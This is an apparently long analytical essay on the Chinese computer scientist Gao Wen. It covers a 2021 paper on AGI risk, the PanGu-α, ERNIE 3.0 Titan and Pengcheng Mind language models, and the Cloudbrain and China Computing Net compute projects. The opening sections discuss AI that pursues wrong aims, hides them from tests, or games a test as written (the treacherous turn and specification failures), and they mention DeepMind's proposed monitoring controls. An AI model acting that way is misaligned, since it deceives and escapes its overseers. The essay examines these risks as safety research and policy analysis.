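Some of the advice for AGI in use is about ordinary AI. The authors recommend better deepfake detection, supported by legislation and training for journalists, and care with third-party software components. They mention aircraft accidents in which the autopilot was faulty and the crew couldn't switch to manual control.

The rest comes from Bostrom. The authors go through his four methods of "motivation selection", which means choosing an AI's goals in advance.

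Direct specification means writing down the AI's rules or goals. The famous example is science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics", the first of which forbids a robot to harm people. Liu and colleagues ask what counts as "harm" and as "human", how to weigh one harm against another, and why the law ignores animals and digital minds. Specifying results can also go wrong. An AI told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

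Domesticity means giving the AI modest aims, so that it wants to affect only a small part of the world. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, gives the example of an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. Gao and his co-authors translate "domesticity" as 驯化, which means taming, and so suggests subduing a wild system rather than building one with modest aims. Augmentation means starting with an agent whose motives are already decent, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, and making it more intelligent. Gao and his co-authors doubt that it would keep those motives. With indirect normativity, developers give the AI a procedure for working out the right standards and leave the reasoning to the AI. They list no drawback for this method, though people would have to trust the system where they understand it least.

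They don't recommend any one of the four. They think people are unlikely to write a full set of detailed rules and get it right the first time, and most of Bostrom's readers would agree. But the reading-group guide raises a good objection. The famous failures of specification mostly show that a few people can't produce a watertight rule in a short time, and a thousand researchers working for ten years might do much better.

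Motivation selection leads to the "value-loading problem", which is how to get an AI to pursue human values. Liu and colleagues say nobody could list the right motive for every situation, because the table would be infinitely long, so people would have to express values through formulas and rules. They suggest evolutionary algorithms, which generate random candidate rules and discard those that score badly. They also suggest reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize its reward and, they think, accumulates values as it does so.

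Bostrom discusses both methods in the same order, but gives warnings that Liu and colleagues leave out. An evolutionary search may find something that passes the test as written but isn't at all what the testers wanted. An agent trained by reinforcement gets better at obtaining reward without acquiring new ultimate goals, so in his view it isn't really learning human values. Liu and colleagues then say that copying how human values evolved would be extremely difficult and would work only for an emulation of a whole brain, which would need very powerful microscopes and supercomputers. This leaves a reader who wants to start work on value loading with very little to try.

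*Superintelligence 20* quotes at length from a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks that Bostrom exaggerates the problem. Davis argues that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would need a good grasp of their morality, and he can't see why it would then be hard to make it follow that morality. He suggests telling it to do nothing that a chosen set of admirable dead people would seriously have disapproved of. He is probably right that understanding morality is the easier part, and the point about infinite tables is less convincing now for that reason. But a confidence trickster can understand honesty very well without being honest, and the treacherous turn is a worry about an AI's motives.

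The authors end by calling for international cooperation and the training of experts. They write that AGI can serve society well only if humanity combines its scientific strength, and they recommend that China look to a 2018 declaration in which 25 European countries agreed to work together on AI. That declaration covered AI research and its uses in general, so it is a weak precedent for sharing control of something as powerful as AGI.

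### A catastrophe "by default"

The paper concludes, in its best-known sentence, that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result is bound to be disaster. Bostrom had put this as a question, in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", and Liu and colleagues answer it more firmly than their arguments allow. They show that a self-improving AGI might have the wrong aims and that tests might not reveal it, but not that its aims would certainly be wrong.

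"By default" here means "if nobody takes precautions." In the next sentence of the Chinese text, the authors write that people must keep looking for ways to prevent this ending, and should design a *controlled* intelligence explosion, setting the initial conditions so that the results always stay within what humanity can accept. So they hope to start AI self-improvement safely and don't propose a ban, which would be a much less ambitious goal.

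Readers abroad have mostly focused on the warning. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, list the sentence first among their quotations from China and credit it to scientists in Peking University's computer science department, without naming Gao. They were collecting statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the quotation shows that people at a leading Chinese university would publish this view, but not how many others shared it.

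Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, includes the condition about countermeasures. He says the paper's arguments are "not especially novel" but finds the paper notable because of Gao's influence in technical and political circles. He calls the paper and Gao's later lectures on the subject an early sign that some very influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk. His assessment seems fair, although it makes the paper more important politically than as research.

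The English translation uses "security" for 安全 throughout, because the translators thought that choosing between "safety" and "security" each time would take too much subjective judgement. The authors also blur the two in places. They complain that China lags behind the international frontier on AGI security, and that its academics and companies concentrate on developing AI and pay little attention to the value of AGI security or the need for it. Their examples of foreign attention include a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, which is about safety, and the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which they call the "AI Security Commission".

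### What has happened since

The complaint about neglect was reasonable in 2021. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Sheehan notes that three months after the paper came out, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance asked that AI always remain under human control, though he doesn't suggest the paper was the cause. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and America.

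Some Chinese scientists now go further than Gao's group did. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Official priorities have changed less. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from around the end of 2025, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of AGI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon.

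The paper's more ordinary concerns have held up well. The same think tank tested AI models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Interpretability is still a serious problem: *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* judged in 2026 that researchers were very far from interpreting any significant mechanism in a deep learning system. Other groups are doing some of the measuring that the 2021 paper's assessment scheme lacked. In July 2026 Concordia AI announced in *AI Safety in China* a new version of a platform that monitors the risks of the most advanced models, and reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. At a forum in Shanghai that summer, Concordia's speakers discussed recursive self-improvement, which the 2021 paper had placed in an unknown future era.

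The fear that AGI would pursue aims of its own has become mainstream at Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind treat it as one of the main ways in which AGI could do severe harm. They propose monitoring and access controls that would limit the damage even if a system did have the wrong aims. Their approach resembles the Chinese authors' rules on actions but is much more detailed. It shows that well-placed engineers take the danger seriously enough to plan for it, though this is weaker evidence than seeing a capable system act against its developers would be.

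The forecast about brains has proved the least accurate. In April 2025, Dragan, Shah and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* that AGI "could be here within the coming years". They defined it as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and didn't require consciousness. The progress behind such statements came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without any finer analysis of the brain. A single network of this kind can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, so it already has much of the range that Liu and colleagues called the fundamental difference between AGI and weak AI.

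They might reply that large models are the kind of "system update" they had in mind, or that a model without consciousness isn't AGI, no matter how much it can do. Neither reply would explain why a paper about the route to AGI never mentions language models, even though the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang has led, was one of the first organisations in China to build them.

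## What does he think large models can do?

In April 2021, the month Gao and his co-authors submitted their paper on AGI, researchers from Huawei and Pengcheng Laboratory announced what they believed was the largest Chinese language model yet. It was a "large model" (大模型), the usual Chinese term for a neural network trained on very large datasets and with billions of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. The laboratory later helped Baidu train a bigger model and then built one of its own.

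Gao signed papers about two of these three models, and he promoted one of them in a talk.

### PanGu-α

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, describe a model that writes Chinese by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. They trained versions with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. They wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained mainly on English and offered only through a restricted online service.

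The team started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1. About two-thirds of the kept text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and more than a quarter from e-books. The team removed advertisements, duplicates and spam, along with web pages and e-book texts containing more than three of 724 "sensitive words", which they had collected by hand.

The team used 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chips, running Huawei's MindSpore software. The largest model took up about 750 gigabytes and each chip had only 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to split the model across chips. They divided its 64 layers into 16 stages and split the work of each stage among eight chips. A complete copy therefore needed 128 chips, and 16 copies worked on different text at once. Partway through, the team gave up half of the chips for other experiments.

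It is hard to say how good the largest version was, because the team ran its benchmark tests only on the two smaller ones. The smallest beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 11 of 16 tasks when neither had seen any worked examples. With a few examples it won on 13. (The text of the paper gives 14, but its own scores support 13.)

The 13-billion-parameter version, five times the size of the smallest, did better than it on most tasks. When given worked examples on a general knowledge test, it gave exactly the right answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the smallest. But on a simple reasoning test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 51% for the smallest. Guessing would score about a third.

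Zeng and colleagues report only perplexity and writing samples for the largest version. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. It fell from 19.3 for the smallest model to 15.6 for the largest, so the largest was the best at predicting text. The team judged about 90% of the largest model's poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable. Its long answers to questions were worse. When they asked how clever cats can be, it cited American scientists and mentioned cats that had had cosmetic surgery and cats that enjoyed fishing.

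The team thought all three versions were under-trained because their errors were still falling when training stopped. They hadn't decided whether to publish the models or offer them through an online service.

### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

In December 2021, *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) announced a model with 260 billion parameters. Gao is the 28th of the paper's 29 authors. Three others came from his laboratory and the remaining 25 from Baidu, including Wang Haifeng, who is listed last. The laboratory supplied some of the computing power, which may be enough to explain why Gao, its director, is an author.

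Baidu's engineers had 4 terabytes of Chinese text. They trained the model on Ascend chips at Pengcheng and on Baidu's Nvidia V100s, using PaddlePaddle, Baidu's counterpart to MindSpore. The Ascend chips lost a lot of time on the model's smaller layers until the engineers rebalanced the work. After that, 1,920 chips trained it more than twice as fast as 1,568 had before.

Titan differed from PanGu-α mainly in learning from a knowledge graph as well as ordinary text. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them. In training, the engineers either hid the relation and had the model predict it from a sentence about the same two things, or hid words in the sentence and had the model predict them with the help of the triple.

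They also trained Titan to distinguish human writing from text that an earlier ERNIE model had written, so that it could rank its own drafts and discard the worst. They described this as making the output "credible", which overstates what the method does. It would catch repetition and contradictory sentences, but it could easily miss a fluently written falsehood.

Sun and colleagues reported that Titan did better than previous models on 68 datasets. The gains from size were often tiny on tasks the models were specially trained for. On one set of shopping reviews, ERNIE 3.0, which has 10 billion parameters, correctly classified whether the reviewer was pleased 86.0% of the time, compared with 86.3% for Titan. Size seems to have mattered more on tasks without special training. Titan correctly filled in 66% of the missing words in a set of children's stories, compared with 49% for the smaller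 model.

Titan also answered 23% of a set of factual questions in Chinese correctly, compared with 15% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained on little Chinese, so it was fairly easy to beat, and Titan's own score was still low. Titan had not finished training when the paper came out, and the engineers expected it to improve.

### Pengcheng Mind

The laboratory's own model, Pengcheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), followed in 2023. It was based on PanGu-α and came in versions with 7 billion and 201 billion parameters. Peng Cheng Laboratory reported on its code-sharing site that it had trained the model on 1.5 trillion tokens, mostly to work in Chinese but with some ability in English and other languages. That was almost six times the roughly 260 billion tokens used for the largest PanGu-α, which was about the same size as the larger Pengcheng Mind. Using more text was sensible, because PanGu-α's builders had called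 their model under-trained.

The model was again trained on Ascend 910 chips with MindSpore software. Peng Cheng Laboratory gave a layout that works out to 3,456 chips in an earlier description, written when training had reached 1 trillion tokens. Outsiders needed 16 chips to run the larger version and 144 to adapt it, which must have ruled out most university groups.

The laboratory posted the code and invited people to apply for a trial of the model. It also disclaimed responsibility for any trouble the model might cause, including "public opinion risks". The posting included no test scores, so it doesn't show how well Mind performed.

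The laboratory wanted Mind for reasons unrelated to AGI. Its staff hoped the model would become a "seed application" for China Computing Net, the laboratory's project to link computing centres across the country, and would draw more universities and companies into working with Chinese chips and software.

| | PanGu-α | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Pengcheng Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 | 2021 | 2023 |
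| Parameters (largest version) | 207 billion | 260 billion | 201 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 1.5 trillion tokens |
| Chips | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910, Nvidia V100 | Ascend 910 |
| Software | MindSpore | PaddlePaddle | MindSpore |
| Longest passage handled in training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Gao's name | On a 2022 paper | On the main paper | No individuals named |

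### How the models look in 2026

All three are now outdated. The 2021 papers tested whether a model could sort news headlines or choose the right idiom to fill a gap, whereas people now ask the leading models to write large programs and solve scientific problems.

The design has changed too. PanGu-α, Titan and Mind are "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, while "sparse" models use only some at a time. In 2021 Sun and colleagues knew of no sparse model that had beaten the dense ones. Zeng and colleagues were more hopeful about sparse designs, which they expected to make big models cheaper to train and run.

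The hopeful view has held up better. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) describes Intern-S1-Pro, a sparse model that another state-backed laboratory released openly in February 2026. Its trillion parameters are divided among 512 "experts", and for each problem it uses the eight most suitable, or about 22 billion parameters. It is about five times the size of Pengcheng Mind but uses only about a ninth as many parameters at a time.

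### What Gao said under his own name

Gao made his own case for large models in a talk for AI for Good, a United Nations programme. His slides (Gao, 2020, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*) are in Chinese and English. The programme filed them under December 2020, but they include test results from June 2021, so he must have finished this version in June 2021 or later.

He lists three requirements for large models. They must have enough computing power for training, they must have a great deal of data, which has to be protected, and they must be open source. The Chinese text uses "must" (必须) for all three. The English text is softer, using only "should" for open source.

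Gao's claims for the models are mostly practical. He repeats the comparison with CPM, using the correct figure of 13 tasks. He also presents a 13-billion-parameter PanGu that his laboratory trained on 300 gigabytes of Chinese and 10 gigabytes each of Arabic, Urdu, Thai and Hindi. By his figures, it beat Baidu's translation service 43.7 to 34.3 from Arabic into Chinese and 20.4 to 14.6 from Chinese into Arabic, though he doesn't name the measure. If the scores are sound, the model learned a useful skill in a language that made up only about 3% of its training text.

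PanGu was one of a planned family of five models. The others were for images, several kinds of data at once, translation between many languages, and graphs (networks of connected items). Gao's diagram for the image model, Dasheng, starts with a very large general network. Engineers then distil it, which means training a smaller network to imitate it, and retrain the smaller network for jobs such as managing traffic. Here the large model is a starting point for making tools, and Gao doesn't suggest that it understands anything or ever might.

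There is one hint of something grander, but it is weak. Gao's English heading for the laboratory's computing cluster calls it "A Must-have Infrastructure", while the Chinese heading calls it essential infrastructure for "moving towards intelligence" (走向智能). In Chinese technology policy, 智能 is applied to everything from factories to traffic lights and usually means little more than "smart".

Gao is most emphatic about openness. In a comparison of PanGu and GPT-3, he ticks all four columns for PanGu (open data, algorithms, model and service) but only the service column for GPT-3. He adds that PanGu was the first to have its code, model and corpus released in full. The following year, he was the last of five authors on *鹏程·盘古* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese paper about the model. The paper also calls PanGu the world's first fully open Chinese model of its type with 200 billion parameters.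 Its English abstract keeps "world's first" but doesn't mention openness.

Gao's claim about the corpus calls for some caution because in April 2021 the PanGu-α team was still working out whether the law would let it release all of the training data or only part. Nearly 300 gigabytes of that data was e-books. Gao may have meant that the laboratory had released what it could.

He also says that the laboratory cleaned the data "to ensure that the data is non-biased". No cleaning could guarantee that, and by choosing a list of sensitive words, the team also chose which subjects would appear less in the training data. Large parts of these slides are publicity for the laboratory.

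### Did he think bigger models would be enough?

Gao's slides don't list any weaknesses. He doesn't mention the illogical answers that the PanGu-α team had reported, or their view that nobody had yet studied the behaviour of such models systematically. This is unsurprising, since the talk was meant to attract users.

The Titan paper, which lists Gao as an author, comes closer to criticizing large models. Sun and colleagues write that users still struggle to control what these models produce and to get factually accurate text. They add that most earlier models had learned only from plain text and lacked common sense. To address these problems, they used the knowledge graph and the extra training on "credible" and controllable writing. On this view, developers should change what a model learns from as well as make it bigger. Sun and colleagues were also enthusiastic about size, and wrote of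 the "enormous potential" GPT-3 had shown.

But Gao was only one of the 29 authors, so this may not be his own view.

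## Why does he treat computing power as national infrastructure?

Gao thinks people should be able to use computing power as they use electricity, from a shared supply, without owning the machines. DoNews's *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026), a brief AI-written news item, reports that he gave this as the long-term goal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. The idea fits his earlier slides for AI for Good, which put computing power first among the requirements for large models.

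By then it was also official policy. In April 2026 the Politburo listed the computing network as one of six national networks, along with those for power, water, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Jinri Redian's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), an announcement for a conference that Gao's laboratory co-hosted, traces the idea to the "national public computing platform" that followed the 2017 AI plan. His laboratory's clusters, and his timetable for linking them to others, are therefore better evidence of his views than the slogan.

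### Three generations of Cloudbrain

Engineers usually measure a cluster's peak speed in petaflops (P). One P is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Pengcheng Cloudbrain began at 100P in 2018, and the second generation reached 1,000P in 2020. The third will have 16,000P when it is complete, according to Southern Daily's *首次斩获两个一等奖！广东牵头14项成果获国家科学技术奖* (2026).

| | Cloudbrain I | Cloudbrain II | Cloudbrain III |
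|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018 | 2020 | Partly running since October 2026 |
| Peak speed | 100P | 1,000P | 16,000P when complete |
| Processors | Not reported | Huawei Ascend 910 | Chinese-made, model not reported |
| Links between chips | Not reported | Not reported | "Supernode" design |
| Rankings | None reported | First in IO500 and AIPerf500 | First in IO500, June 2026 |

Cloudbrain II made the laboratory well known. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) calls it the first very large AI computing system made entirely in China, which implies that Cloudbrain I relied on at least some foreign parts.

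Ruisi's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026) describes Cloudbrain III as being built and operated at the same time. The laboratory put 10,000P of it into trial operation in mid-October 2026. The new cluster has a "supernode" design, which connects a group of chips so closely that they work almost as one computer. Chips training a large model constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them waiting.

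The new cluster already holds a record for storage speed. At a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June 2026, it scored 603,334 on IO500, a ranking of how fast systems read, write and look up data. Science and Technology Daily's *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026) explains that the cluster's engineers let data pass directly between the network hardware and the disks, so that one storage unit can move 500 gigabytes a second. The whole system can move more than 100 terabytes a second.

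Cloudbrain III came first in IO500's overall and research lists. Another Chinese system led the lists for storage in regular production use, according to People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用* (2026). Fast storage helps in training because the chips need a steady supply of data and engineers must save the model regularly in case something breaks. But IO500 doesn't measure how fast a cluster trains a model, so the result isn't evidence that Cloudbrain III is the world's best AI computer.

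### The national award

On 8 July 2026 the Cloudbrain project, led by Pengcheng Laboratory, won a first prize in the National Science and Technology Progress Award for 2025. *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University, the speech-technology company iFlytek and China's three big telecoms operators among its partners. Both of Gao's employers, Pengcheng Laboratory and Peking University, were therefore among the winners.

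The winning project's full name includes "industrialisation" as well as the computing system, and much of the praise was for what other organisations did with the design. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily credits the project with guiding the construction of 25 AI computing centres in cities such as Beijing and Wuhan. It also says iFlytek, China Mobile and others later built more than ten clusters of at least 10,000 Ascend chips each, and that shipments of the chips concerned have passed a million.

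Newspapers wrote these accounts to celebrate the prize, and it is hard to know how many of the chips Huawei would have sold anyway. Southern Daily reports that Cloudbrain II has supported the training of nearly a thousand Chinese models, while Zhong and colleagues put the number at more than a thousand.

The Shenzhen newspaper calls the cluster's data handling and computing capacity "internationally leading" (国际领先), but its ability to train models across many chips only "internationally advanced" (国际先进), a lower grade in Chinese technical appraisals. Training across many chips matters most for building a large model.

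### How long does a large model take to train?

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 × parameters × tokens calculations. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The largest PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters and learned from roughly 260 billion tokens:

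6 × (207 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ calculations

Cloudbrain II's peak is 1,000P, or 10¹⁸ calculations a second. No cluster sustains its peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. If Cloudbrain II ran at 30% of its peak, it would do 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second and finish in about 12.5 days.

That assumes the team had the whole cluster, but they started with 2,048 chips. Huawei rated the Ascend 910 at 256 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so those chips provided about 524P, which raises the estimate to 24 days. The team also gave up half the chips partway through. If that was at the midpoint, training took about 36 days, or 53 if utilisation was 20%. These are estimates, but they show that a 1,000P cluster was a reasonable size for the models of 2021.

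Models have grown much larger since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Training a dense model of that size on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ calculations. A sparse model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time would take 9 × 10²⁴, because only the parameters in use count.

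| Training time at 30% utilisation | Cloudbrain II (1,000P) | Cloudbrain III in October 2026 (10,000P) | Cloudbrain III complete (16,000P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, whole cluster | 12.5 days | 30 hours | 19 hours |
| Sparse trillion-parameter model | 347 days | 35 days | 22 days |
| Dense trillion-parameter model | 19 years | 694 days | 434 days |

Cloudbrain II is now too small for this kind of work, even with a sparse design. Cloudbrain III is big enough for the sparse model if nobody else is using it. Southern Daily reports that the laboratory opens 70% of Cloudbrain II's machine time to outsiders. If it did the same with Cloudbrain III and used the remaining 30% for a model of its own, the final training run would take 72 days instead of 22. Developers also need computing power for earlier experiments and for running the finished model.

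### What China Computing Net links

Sharing existing computing power is one response to a shortage. Pengcheng Laboratory announced its plan for China Computing Net in May 2022 and opened the first phase the following month, linking Cloudbrain to more than 20 public AI computing centres with a combined computing power of 2,300P. Southern Daily reported that the network had more than 40 clusters in over 20 cities by July 2026, but did not give an updated total for their speed.

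The figures for a national scheme with a similar name, the "nationally integrated computing network", are much bigger. Xinhua's *算力网如何迈向价值释放新阶段？* (2026) reported in July that the scheme's monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million P, about 72% of China's AI computing power. The national total had grown to 2.59 million P by the end of September, up 146% in a year, Liu Wenqiang of a state institute for the electronics industry told a conference in Changsha in November (Rednet, *大咖说丨刘文强*, 2026).

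Gao seems to use "China Computing Net" for the national scheme too. In DoNews's account of his Shanghai speech, he divided the work into three stages:

- The first brings the country's computing resources together. He considered it 70% complete, apparently because the national platform covered about 70% of AI computing power.
- The second, which should take about five years, gets centres to work together, with software deciding where each job should run.
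- In the third, more than ten years further off, users would no longer notice where their jobs ran. This is the stage at which computing would resemble electricity.

IT Home's *高文院士 WAIC 2026 发言：中国算力网第一阶段已完成 70%* (2026) also gives the 70% figure in its headline, and reports Gao's estimate that full deployment will take perhaps twenty years. The estimate is revealing because Gao heads the laboratory behind the network and could easily have promised quicker results.

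It also shows that "70% complete" means little. Knowing what a data centre has is much easier than sending it work. Xia Zhongmou, chief architect at a Chinese chip company, told National Business Daily (2026), in *中国工程院院士邬贺铨*, that earlier projects had connected centres physically, but each still ran independently. Wu Hequan, a telecommunications engineer and academician, compared the planned national platform to Meituan's food-delivery app, where customers can see what is available and choose. He added that building the app doesn't put every restaurant on it; someone still has to sign them up.

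### Sending a job to another city

Published accounts describe the aims of these networks in much more detail than their scheduling software, but the basic procedure is fairly clear. Each centre reports what chips it has, how busy they are, how good its service is and what it charges. The network operators report on the lines between centres. A user then submits a program and its data, and specifies how many chips the job needs and how soon it needs them.

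The scheduler has to rule out centres whose chips can't run the program. This is the hard part in China, because centres there have bought chips from many suppliers. A program tuned for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's without changes. Engineers have to replace the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, check that the results still agree, and often tune the program again for speed. A network can give the scheduler more centres to choose from by keeping a version of popular software ready for each type of chip.

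Among the remaining centres, the choice depends on price and distance. Xia would send large, non-urgent jobs to western China, where power is cheap, and keep those that need an instant answer close to their users. The chosen centre receives the program and data, runs the job, returns the result and charges for it. Both Liu and Li Zhaoli, a manager at the cloud company Inspur who spoke to Xinhua, said China still lacks common standards for parts of this process. Liu wanted standard interfaces, standard units of measurement and rules for settling payments between regions.

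### How far is it like electricity?

The comparison with a power grid is good in some respects. Few factories build their own power stations, because one would stand idle at night and be too small at busy times. A university that trains a large model twice a year has the same problem with chips. Sharing lets some users run their work on chips that others don't need that week. Unused computing time, like unused generating capacity, can't be saved for later.

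But computing power isn't as interchangeable as electricity. A kettle works the same when the grid switches from coal to wind, whereas software may need changing when its computing power comes from a different source. The time computing power takes to reach the user can also matter.

Moving data does not always take long. PanGu-α's 1.1 terabytes of cleaned text would take about two and a half hours to send over a line carrying one gigabit a second. The 80 terabytes of raw text it came from would take more than a week, so it makes sense to clean data before sending it. According to Xia, users in Beijing or Shenzhen may have to wait more than 50 milliseconds for a response from western centres. That delay is irrelevant to an overnight calculation but too long for some services that must react immediately.

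The comparison is weakest for training one very large model. Two power stations can supply one city, but two half-sized clusters in different cities are a poor substitute for a single big one, because the copies of a model that train side by side have to keep combining their corrections. For PanGu-α, one set of corrections at two bytes per parameter comes to 414 gigabytes. Sending it over a ten-gigabit line would take about five and a half minutes, whereas the 2,048 chips in the example above could do the arithmetic for a million tokens in eight seconds, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting. Engineers can exchange corrections less often or compress them, but this makes training harder to get right.

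Even a single site has trouble at this scale. Li Bin, an executive at the computer maker Sugon, told People's Daily that going from 10,000 chips to 100,000 takes more than multiplying by ten. One weak chip or connection can slow the whole machine, and more parts mean more breakdowns.

The network should become more useful as demand shifts towards inference, the running of finished models, which Liu expects to make up 85% of demand for AI computing by 2030. Each question to a chatbot is a fairly small, separate job, so a scheduler can spread a million questions across many centres. Gao's electricity comparison therefore suits inference much better than it suits the training of large models, which his laboratory is known for.

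### The gap with the United States

Huawei owns the chips in a large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the data centre directory of the American research group Epoch AI, draws on satellite images, company statements and other evidence. It estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a common unit of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they convert another chip to this unit by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's.

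The complete Cloudbrain III would equal roughly 16,000 H100s, each of which peaks at about 1P at 16-bit precision, if its advertised speed is also a 16-bit figure. That would make it a fifth the size of Horinger. CLS's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) says the cluster will be China's largest single science facility for research on trillion-parameter models. This may be true of science facilities, but companies have much bigger machines.

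China's officially counted AI computing power is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s by the same conversion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States let China buy three million H200s, a later Nvidia chip, in 2026, China would gain computing power it couldn't produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so those imports alone would exceed China's current total. The comparison is crude, since peak speed ignores memory, software and how much of the equipment is in use. But it suggests that China would still be short of computing power even if a network linked every centre in the country and worked perfectly.

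The main reason is a shortage of good chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data, is especially scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which together make its output roughly 200 times as large. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output.

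Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

### Is a public supply worth building?

In the statements on record, Gao argues that large models need a lot of computing power and that people should be able to get it as easily as electricity. His laboratory's conduct suggests two further arguments. It gives most of Cloudbrain II's time to outsiders, many of whom could not afford such a machine. It also builds with Chinese chips, which gives their makers a large and demanding customer. The government classes Cloudbrain III as major national science infrastructure, much as other countries treat a large telescope, and it is the only project in Shenzhen on the national list for 2021 to 2025.

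Some supporters make bigger economic claims. Southern Daily, for example, cites a statistic that each one-point rise in a computing index brings 0.17% more GDP. The statistic is weak support for any particular cluster, because richer economies also buy more computers.

The most familiar complaint, that China has built too many data centres that nobody uses, has some merit. Xia described some centres running short while others stood idle, and Liu wanted officials to build according to need, monitor how much each centre is used, and check afterwards whether the investment was worthwhile. Nationally, equipment filled 71.4% of the racks in computing facilities in June 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much the equipment was used, since a rack can be full of idle chips.

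The newest big clusters have the opposite problem. Zhao Guangli (2026) reports in *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* that Sugon 8000, a shared system in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made chips, was full within a week of opening in July 2026. It was soon handling more than 150,000 jobs a day. New users get a free or subsidised allowance, so a full machine doesn't prove that they would pay the full cost. But it is good evidence that many people want computing power they can't easily get. Gao's network is meant to fix this mismatch between full centres and empty ones.

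A harder objection is that Chinese chips are worse, so a public network built on them gives users an inferior product. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A researcher could lose a month fixing a program that would have worked on Nvidia's hardware.

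The best argument for a state laboratory may be that it can use new chips before they work well. A chip's software improves when people use it and report what is broken, but no company wants to be the first to struggle with a new chip if its competitors have something better. Pengcheng was an early user of the Ascend 910, and the later clusters at iFlytek and China Mobile suggest that others benefited. Since American export controls make Western chips hard to obtain, many Chinese developers don't have the better alternative anyway.

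Companies now spend far more on computing power than laboratories do. Hou Yu of China International Engineering Consulting, a state-owned firm, told Xinhua that companies would supply more than 70% of investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030. Langfang, a city near Beijing, reports 200,000P, more than twelve times what Cloudbrain III will have. When complete, Cloudbrain III would add about 0.6% to the national total.

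The electricity comparison doesn't require state laboratories to supply most of the country's computing power, though these figures would defeat Gao's case if he meant that they should. Many countries have private power stations on a public grid, with a regulator to set standards and make sure small customers get connected. A computing network could work the same way, with companies owning most of the chips. Pengcheng's useful contributions would then be common standards, early testing of Chinese hardware, and machine time for researchers who can't pay commercial prices. It would need large clusters for the testing and research, but they wouldn't have to be the largest in China.

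## What does he count as an AI security risk?

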